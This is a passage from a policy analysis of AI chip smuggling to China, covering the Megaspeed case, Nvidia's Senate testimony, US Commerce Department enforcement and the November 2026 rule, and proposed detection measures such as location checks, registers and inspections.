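Deliveries continued after the listing. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban (cited in Stanciuc, 2026). McGuire suggests that some may have come from Aivres, which had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres could buy Nvidia chips without a licence because the rules did not cover Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

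The late imports show that Megaspeed could still get Nvidia hardware on a large scale after Nvidia had stopped trusting it. A no-sell list works only if the companies that build and resell servers also follow it. The imports alone do not show that Nvidia broke its own ban or that Aivres broke the law.

### What 50,000 uncatalogued chips prove

Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips but did not catalogue about 50,000 others. At the average price Megaspeed paid, those 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion.

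The gap means that Nvidia did not know where more than a third of a major customer's chips were, but it does not prove that any went to China. The chips may have been in warehouses that inspectors had not visited, and Nvidia now says that further visits have accounted for substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with American inspections, and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

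Counting servers would be weak evidence that the chips are there, because prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe replica servers. Electricity use would be a useful check on servers that are supposed to be running. Fifty thousand chips in eight-chip Blackwell servers would draw almost 90 megawatts, and even the same number of older chips would draw tens of megawatts. That much demand should be easy to find in a data centre's power records.

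The legality of the original sales depends on whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, which even a complete census would not show. Investigators would have to find out who controlled it after the ownership change and who provided the money.

The evidence does little to narrow Epoch AI's range, in which anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 were smuggled. The 86,000 that Nvidia found do not belong in the smuggling total, even if the sales turn out to have been illegal.

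### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly played down the trade. Grunewald notes that Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. The company told the *Financial Times* the same thing that July, and in October 2026 it called smuggling a drop in the bucket.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips to China. He said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the list.

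That account is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's public denial to the *Financial Times*, which came about a month after the no-sell listing. They could both be true if "evidence" is read narrowly, since a refusal to open boxes is grounds for suspicion but not proof of diversion. But readers in July 2025 would not have guessed that Nvidia had just cut off one of its biggest customers in the region over such a suspicion.

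It is also unclear what prompted the listing. Huang attributes it to Nvidia's own checks, but according to the American agencies' timeline, they requested sales records a month earlier, in May. Both could have played a part, and the date of the site visit would help to show whether the checks or the request came first.

Huang's admitted affair with Alice Huang (no relation) also bears on what Nvidia knew. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the suspicion baseless, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. He told senators that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and did not think he had shared sensitive company information with her.

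One statement from Nvidia already looks doubtful. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. Singapore's police concluded nearly the opposite, that she had played down her importance. The lawyer may have believed what he said, but either Nvidia knew little about who ran a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips, or it gave the White House a misleading account.

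Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire says Huang's answers were evasive. Huang also argued that Nvidia could not be held responsible for where its customers sold their machines. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Those records may not be enough for a full count, because many of the machines reached Megaspeed through other companies. McGuire argues that investigators will also have to go through the sales of all Nvidia's customers and trace the chips to individual data centres.

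## What has the US Commerce Department done, and with what resources?

Tracing chips from Nvidia's customers to particular data centres would fall largely to BIS, a small agency that also controls exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products. Its broadest measure against diversion so far, a rule under which most buyers in five countries need a licence for advanced chips, took effect on 19 November 2026. Before that, BIS relied on older tools, some of which it has hardly used against chip diversion, at least publicly.

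### The older tools

A licence requirement stops a sale until officials have reviewed the buyer, but how closely they do so is disputed. In a letter of 12 November 2026, the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means ranking members (2026), both Democrats who oppose the H200 policy, accused Commerce of approving chip sales to Chinese "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If they are right, the reviewers missed that the companies were not at those addresses, which a single visit would have shown.

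BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. It stopped Nvidia's H20 exports that way in April 2025. In the Supermicro case, it put a hold on shipments to the buyer. Its agents can also detain goods at the US border, as they did with Hao Global's boards in Atlanta. BIS sends milder letters to warn a seller that a customer looks risky, or to close a minor case without a fine. It rarely publishes these, and none about diverted AI chips appears to be public.

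The clearest use of the Entity List against alleged chip diversion came on 23 November 2026, when Commerce listed Megaspeed. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list, so in September 2025 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to many affiliates. During a trade truce with China, it then suspended that change until 9 November 2026, unless BIS prolonged the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

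Officers can visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. The two best-known visits involving AI chips are the June 2025 check on Megaspeed in Singapore and the December 2025 inspection at which, prosecutors say, the Supermicro defendants displayed dummy servers. BIS officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government and the buyer to cooperate.

BIS can fine a company without proving that it broke the rules wilfully, and the maximum fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. Its large recent fines were for technology other than AI chips. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS about $95 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that went to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. No BIS fine for diverting Nvidia's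 AI chips appears to be public.

BIS also publishes guidance. Its May 2025 list of warning signs for sellers includes data centres that cannot show they have enough electricity for the chips they are ordering. Anyone who had applied that test honestly would have stopped the Keelung order.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes this to mean that the requirement had stayed in force after the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. That is hard to reconcile with FDD's account, in which the department admitted that Chinese firms had been able to buy without a licence for more than a year. A seller accused of supplying such a subsidiary in that period could cite the reported admission in its defence.

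### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates one licence requirement based on where chips go and another based on who uses them.

The first requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

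Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if the transaction is reported. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centres in Malaysia without applying, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, usually the seller, must report the transaction.

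The second requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies even if the data centre is American-owned.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS already uses for single chips. An H100 has a score of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, it is about 300 B200s, or 38 servers.

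Data centres count as one only if they share work over a network. Ten unconnected sites could each supply a little under the threshold, giving Chinese customers about 7,600 H100e without this licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them as one. Splitting up the chips would hamper training a large model much more than answering users' requests, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

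The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold years after buying its servers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the machines. Centres that were already doing so on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule gives the 90 days to these data centres, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as a grace period for pending chip sales. Goods already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

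This reverses much of an old policy. BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule attaches a condition to the chip itself, requiring whoever holds it to get permission for certain customers, but it still does not call renting out the chip an export.

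The data-centre requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users of online shops and social media. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because many of the Chinese companies that rent chips abroad run such systems, and the same chips can also train or run language models. Unless BIS finds a way to check how the chips are used, it will have to rely on what the customer and the data centre report.

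The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the only export classification written for AI model weights. BIS never enforced that control, so removing it changes little in practice. Stealing weights remains a crime under other laws.

### One sale, before and after

Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company orders 60 servers with eight B200s each, or about 1,200 H100e. It plans to rent 30 of the servers to a Chinese internet company and the rest to local banks.

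In October 2026 the seller checks that the buyer has no Chinese parent and is not on the Entity List, takes a signed statement about the end user, then ships the servers. The seller needs no licence. If the servers leave from Taiwan, nobody has to tell a US agency about the sale. Renting the servers to the Chinese company is generally lawful, whether the company rents 30 of them or all 60.

In December 2026 the seller has to apply to BIS before shipping any servers, because they are going to Malaysia. The 30 servers for the Chinese company amount to 600 H100e, or 9.5 million units, so the data-centre requirement does not apply yet. Six months later the Chinese company asks for 45 servers, which amount to 14 million units, so the cloud company now needs a licence of its own, even though its servers have not moved. If the buyer were American, the seller could have reported the shipment instead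 of applying, but the 45 servers would still have needed a licence.

If the buyer secretly means to send the servers to Shenzhen, the sale is illegal on both dates. But in December the buyer must deceive BIS as well as the seller, and BIS has an address and a quantity on file that it can check later. The application is still only as reliable as the documents supporting it. Prosecutors say Company-1 gave Supermicro false records for about two years, and it could have sent the same records to the government.

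The rule's new requirements apply only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so they do not cover purchases inside the United States. Hao Global and Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate, both bought chips as American companies. Senators had asked Commerce on 12 November to deal with Chinese companies' American subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

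### Why these countries, and at what cost?

BIS says the five countries present an unacceptable risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) argues that the rule includes no country-by-country evidence of this risk and does not show how much of the problem new licences would solve compared with better enforcement of the old ones.

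The criminal cases supply some of the missing evidence. Malaysia and Singapore appear in most of them. Prosecutors say Janford sent chips through Thailand, and 50 of the Keelung servers allegedly went through Indonesia. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, since none of the main prosecutions involves it. India is not on the list, although C4ADS found shipments that had passed through it.

Smugglers could respond by routing chips through a country to which they can be exported without a licence. BIS can add countries to the licence requirement, and it threatens import restrictions or tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion. Both measures work only after someone has noticed the new route.

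Singapore's government responded to the implied criticism by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and saying it was discussing the details with Washington (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). China called the controls "economic coercion".

The rule means delays and paperwork for honest companies. Data centre operators now have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and may have to turn some away while they wait for an answer. Even before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found industry groups and foreign governments wary of giving Washington broad authority over cloud services that cross borders. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which skips the usual consultation, so companies could not comment before it took effect. They have until 19 January 2027 to ask for changes.

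Supporters reply that the old arrangement let Chinese companies use chips they were not allowed to buy. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, made that case in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The argument is strong for the data-centre requirement but weaker for the five-country requirement, which also applies to companies with no Chinese customers.

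BIS says it will review data-centre applications case by case, so the rule's burden depends on how often it approves them. President Trump made that rate harder to predict on 20 November. According to EconoTimes, he told a White House briefing that his administration would not let data centres go abroad, because China would end up with them all, and that he had not briefed his officials. Taken literally, this would mean refusing every application, which is not what the rule provides.

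### Can BIS handle the work?

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. In 2024 the agency had fewer than 200 criminal investigators to cover all controlled products. It also had 11 export control officers abroad, who do many of the site checks. Only one covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to CNAS. BIS made about 1,500 site checks worldwide in fiscal 2023. It may have hired more people since then with its larger budget.

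Company-1 alone bought $2.5 billion of servers, more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter, and the Treasury's 25% share of that would be about $600 million, enough to fund BIS for two and a half years.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 equals about 670 eight-chip servers a week. BIS's 1,500 checks average about 29 a week across all goods and countries.

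That last comparison overstates the difficulty, because one visit can cover thousands of chips. If a typical large site had 50 megawatts, Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity would fill only 28 sites, which a few inspectors could visit every year. But a single officer for the whole region cannot make those visits, switch on a sample of servers, return without warning, and also look for the warehouses and small resellers that appear in the criminal cases.

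Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications were stuck at BIS, and the new rule has since added more. The exclusion for American companies keeps some of the largest buyers out of the queue, which is probably the best reason to think BIS can handle the load. Malaysia's 117 approved projects would add few applications to the tens of thousands the agency handles each year. But staff might have to trace a chain of owners through several countries for each one, and if they approved a smuggler in haste, the smuggler would have a valid licence to show the seller.

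### The inquiry into the Megaspeed case

Commerce began investigating the company Megaspeed in 2024, and members of Congress want to know whether senior officials hindered the investigation. A lack of staff does not explain what happened in this case.

The Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited *New York Times* reporting that the Megaspeed investigation moved to the Justice Department and changed course after Nvidia's representatives spoke to Commerce officials. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed it to communicate with them. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes a letter from two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, demanding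 documents by 1 December.

Other lawmakers have focused on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that administration officials, including the Treasury Secretary, had identified him as the main obstacle to putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. They asked whether money played a part, because Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm he passed to trusts for his children, held a large stake in Nvidia. They offered no evidence that the stake influenced him. Republicans also wanted to know why Commerce had left Megaspeed off the list, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmakers zero in on Lutnick as classified memo raises explosive questions* (2026).

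Commerce denies any interference. "BIS conducts all enforcement strictly by the book," a spokesperson said, including on chip smuggling. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance. Justice and Commerce say in their joint account of the case that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 visit. They do not accuse anyone at Nvidia or Commerce of wrongdoing.

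The transfer is weak evidence of a cover-up, because BIS cannot bring criminal charges and eventually has to send a serious case to Justice. The date of the transfer matters more, because if Justice had taken over by August, Nvidia was talking to people who no longer ran the criminal case. If the transfer came after Nvidia's call, the suspicion is more reasonable, though the timing would not prove that the call prompted the transfer.

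The delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List is harder to defend. Commerce needs much less evidence for a listing than prosecutors need for a conviction, yet it listed the company 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Investigators sometimes avoid a listing so as not to alert a suspect, but Alice Huang had attended the June 2025 site check herself, so there was little secrecy left to protect.

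The White House seems to have taken over some of Commerce's role. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own rule. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), described the department as "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down.

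Commerce's inspector general announced an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips. On 2 December Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked for it to cover whether Lutnick had told Kessler to intervene in the Megaspeed case on Nvidia's behalf. She also asked whether the department tracks the investments of officials who make export control decisions (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026).

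## What further measures could catch more diverted chips?

Investigators have often found diverted chips by luck, through a tip or irregular paperwork. Five proposals would make detection more reliable or cut off a source of supply: location checks, rewards for informants, a register of who holds each chip, random inspections, and a licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States. None would switch off a chip that is already running in China, but they could reduce how long a buyer keeps diverting chips.

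### Timing a chip's replies

Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is, because a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Even by radio, which is faster than fibre, the limit would be 1,500 km. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer nearby. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, described location proofs based on such cryptographic challenges in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025).

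Suppose a buyer declares that a server will run in Kuala Lumpur, and there is a landmark in the same city. If the server is there, it replies to the landmark within a few milliseconds. If someone moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the signal needs at least 12.5 milliseconds each way, so a reply takes at least 25 milliseconds. Cable detours and router delays would add to that. The server would therefore always fail a test that requires a reply within 10 milliseconds.

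A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested, so the landmark has to repeat the test and use the fastest reply. The time limit also has to suit the location. Taipei is only about 800 km from Shenzhen, so with a landmark in Taipei, the Keelung servers could have passed a 10-millisecond test even from Shenzhen. To pass with a limit of 1 millisecond of travel time, they would have had to be within 100 km of Taipei, which excludes the Chinese coast.

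The check would have been most useful against Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case. A dummy server has no chip to sign a reply, so the missing machines would have stopped replying as soon as they left. Company-1's purchases averaged about $104 million a month. If Supermicro had stopped selling after three months of failed checks, the loss might have been around $300 million instead of up to $2.5 billion, though a few unusually large months would raise the lower figure.

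### Nvidia's software and chips kept offline

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. The software monitors locations using Nvidia's own servers and was to cover Blackwell chips first, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*.

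The software was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to adopt it. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement should cover a company like Megaspeed, but it might not cover a server reseller like Flying Tiger, the buyer in the Keelung case.

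The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

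Other evidence supports Foster. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). The method clearly works when the owner cooperates, but it is much less certain how well it resists tampering by the owner.

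A chip can also do useful work without any outside connection. A commenter on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, pointed out that if a Chinese data centre blocked remote connections, tracking technology could only disable the chip or do nothing. The Chip Security Act, the main tracking bill in Congress, does not require Commerce to disable anything, so a smuggled chip would keep working.

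If honest owners are expected to reply, a chip that goes offline is grounds for suspicion. If 500 servers declared in Malaysia have not replied for a month, BIS has an address to visit and a reason to hold the buyer's next order. This is harder to apply to customers with good reasons to isolate their machines, such as banks and defence ministries, which would need to be inspected instead.

### The argument about back doors

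Nvidia's slogan against such mandates is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." By August 2025, China had accused the company of already putting back doors in its chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also objects that required location checks could weaken the security of the systems the chips run.

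Supporters at the Center for AI Safety reply in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches, but this overstates the text. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version the bill's House sponsor offered in June, says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing. It also does not change Commerce's other enforcement powers.

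The technical reply is better. A timing check needs a signed number, but not access to the customer's data or control of the chip. It does, however, add software that accepts messages from outside, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker in. Foster's original proposal also gave Beijing some reason for suspicion. Reuters reported in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up, which would effectively be a kill switch.

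The bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office also estimates that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, but this covers only supplying information on request. It excludes building and running the checks, because the office does not count conditions on an export licence as mandates.

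### Paying informants

An employee of Benlin Yuan's company led agents to 85 A100s without being paid to do so. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who give BIS credible information about illegal exports, according to its sponsor, South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds (quoted in New Kerala, 2026).

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, has long paid informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The maximum civil fine for Hao Global's first lot of chips, worth $10.8 million, would be about $21.6 million. If BIS collected all of it and paid rewards at the same rates, an informant would receive between $2.2 million and $6.5 million, a strong incentive for a warehouse worker.

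Rewards on this model come out of fines, so they are paid only when the government collects one. BIS has published no fine for diverting AI chips, and a pass-through company may have no assets left by the time investigators reach it. The programme would therefore appeal more to staff at large server makers and distributors than to staff at shell companies. Paying a share of seized goods as well would help, since the New Jersey shipment alone was worth $30.3 million.

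A small agency might also get more weak or malicious tips than it can handle, some of them from competitors. But a tip that names a warehouse takes little effort to check. In New Jersey, agents followed up on one the same day and had the chips within three days. Fear of reprisals is harder to overcome, because no American agency can protect a clerk in Malaysia or Shenzhen who reports an employer.

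### A register of chips and their holders

Under a register, each seller would report a chip's serial number and its next holder, and that holder would have to report any resale. Huizenga's text lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. Commerce could demand the information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

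Commerce would not have to do any of this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory. The bill has also become weaker on reporting. In the March version that Rehman quotes, Commerce's final rule would include a duty to tell BIS when a check could not rule out diversion. In the June version, the rule "may" include one. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial, had presented reporting by chipmakers as one of the bill's main provisions.

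A register could have helped in the Aperia case in Singapore, where prosecutors say two other companies acquired 917 servers from an Aperia company in 41 transactions. If either side had reported the first transaction, the register would have contradicted Aperia's claim to be the end user while 40 transactions were still to come. If neither side had reported anything, each unreported sale would have been a separate offence, probably easier to prove than anyone's intent when the servers were ordered.

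A register might also have made Nvidia's no-sell list work better. Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips, or about 23,000 at the average price it paid, after Nvidia put it on the list. If the register had required other suppliers to name Megaspeed as the next holder before shipping, Nvidia or BIS could have stepped in.

A chip register would be a modest database. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock is equivalent to about 22 million H100s, and Britain alone registers around 40 million vehicles. The register would contain only what people declare, and smugglers would make false declarations, but investigators could compare those declarations with what they find. If they seized a chip on its way to Shenzhen that was registered in Johor, they would know at once who was supposed to have it. At present they may have to trace the chip through the records of several companies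 in several countries.

Cloud companies have a legitimate worry about secrecy, since a complete register would show where each of them was building and how fast.

### Random inspections

An inspector should pick serial numbers at random from the seller's records and ask the buyer to show each machine running. A sample drawn from the servers in the warehouse may include replicas but cannot include servers that have been removed. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers, the chance of finding at least one missing server is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

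| Share of servers missing | Picks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 37% | 7 |

The last two rows match known cases. If no servers left Company-1 beyond the $510 million worth that prosecutors describe, about 20% of its purchases would have been missing. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia had not catalogued at Megaspeed were 37% of the total. Seven picks would probably have exposed a gap that size, even among the roughly 17,000 servers that Megaspeed's purchases would fill. For a large fleet, the number of picks needed depends almost entirely on the share missing.

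A missing server is grounds for questions but not proof of diversion, since servers break down and are sent away for repair. If an honest operator has 2% of its machines away for repair at any time, a random sample of 59 will include at least one missing machine about 70% of the time. The operator would need repair records that an inspector could check.

Surprise matters more to an audit than sample size. Rehman objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. The Supermicro defendants allegedly had time to set out dummy servers before the Commerce Department's visit, which supports this argument.

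Such inspections would be fairly cheap. Malaysia's data-centre capacity would fill about 28 large sites. If two inspectors spent a week at each site four times a year, that would take 224 weeks of work a year, enough for about five people. The Congressional Budget Office assumes a cost of $240,000 per employee, so five would cost $1.2 million a year before travel. Inspecting warehouses and small sites would add to that.

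The main obstacle is that BIS needs the buyer's consent to inspect, but it could make short-notice visits a condition of the licences that the November rule requires. A buyer could still turn inspectors away, but would risk getting no more chips. BIS would have much less leverage over a company that has already bought all the chips it wants.

### Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States

Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate, could buy Nvidia chips without a licence, which McGuire calls a loophole. Closing it would mean requiring a licence, or at least a report, when a Chinese-owned company buys advanced chips inside the United States. This could have restricted Aivres, one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. It would not have affected Hao Global or Janford, whose alleged organisers were individuals running small American companies. A Chinese buyer could also avoid the requirement by buying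 through a company whose ownership was harder to trace.

The November rule has already made the Aivres route harder. Aivres would now need a licence to ship chips to a company like Megaspeed in Singapore, although it could still ship without one to a country outside the five if the buyer there had no Chinese parent on paper.

The strongest objection to a ban is that a Chinese-owned company may want chips for a data centre in Virginia, where American agents can inspect them far more easily than in Malaysia. Such a purchase is not diversion, and a ban would punish companies for their ownership. A requirement to report purchases and resales would meet most of that objection, and BIS would learn about large orders before the chips were shipped abroad. The Chip Security Act would not create this requirement, because Huizenga's text excludes chips located in the United States.

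### What Congress may pass in December

McGuire wrote on 5 December that Congress was likely to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act by the end of the year. Negotiators want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

| Bill | Main effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Commerce must require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not been diverted | In the planned defence package |
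| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | In the planned defence package |
| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and presses allies to do the same | In the planned defence package |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards informants | Passed the Senate in May; no House vote reported |

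Of the three bills in the package, only the Chip Security Act is mainly about diversion. The AI Overwatch Act would protect the existing Blackwell ban from a change of policy, and Faisal says it also covers remote access. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips.

The Chip Security Act has broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) carried a report that all three bills would go into the Senate's version of the defence bill. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

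Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed and says they could release the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

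A late reversal is still possible. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The administration also sees less need for new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

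The Senate passed the informant bill separately, by unanimous consent, on 20 May. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the latest action as "held at the desk", meaning the House had received the bill but had not sent it to a committee.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce may not require timed replies. Huizenga's text would also allow on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions. Commerce would have a year to impose the first requirements, so a law signed in December 2026 might change nothing for exporters until December 2027. Stronger measures could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

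## Has enforcement reduced the supply of smuggled chips so far?

Enforcement has probably made smuggled chips scarcer in China during 2026 than they would otherwise have been. Nobody measures the flow, and the published estimates stop at the end of 2025, so we don't know whether fewer chips arrived in 2026 than in 2025. The best evidence for 2026 is prices. In late 2025, an eight-chip B300 server cost about 14% more in China than in the United States. By late November 2026, vendors in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the American price. But enforcement is only one of several causes of that rise.

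### From price to supply

The price of servers in China goes up if fewer arrive and demand stays the same, or if the same number arrive and demand grows.

Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million yuan to 7 million. Suppose a 1% higher price cuts purchases by about 1%. If demand did not change, buyers got 4/7 as many servers, or 43% fewer. If demand grew by 75%, they got the same number as before. If it tripled, they got 71% more, which would mean smuggling was growing fast.

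Demand did grow a lot. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the world's token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes) rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Three Chinese developers reported increases of up to six or seven times within a few months. The need for chips grows more slowly than token use because developers also make their models more efficient, but 75% growth is easy to believe. So we can't conclude from the price rise alone that supply fell.

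Comparing the Chinese price with the American one controls for some worldwide causes of high prices, such as more expensive memory. But the American list price understates how scarce the chips are everywhere, because Nvidia's customers wait in line instead of bidding up the price. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

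Rents adjust faster than list prices. The rent of a B300 rose 70%, from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup, cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The list price of a server rose about 10% over the same period.

### The price of a B300 server

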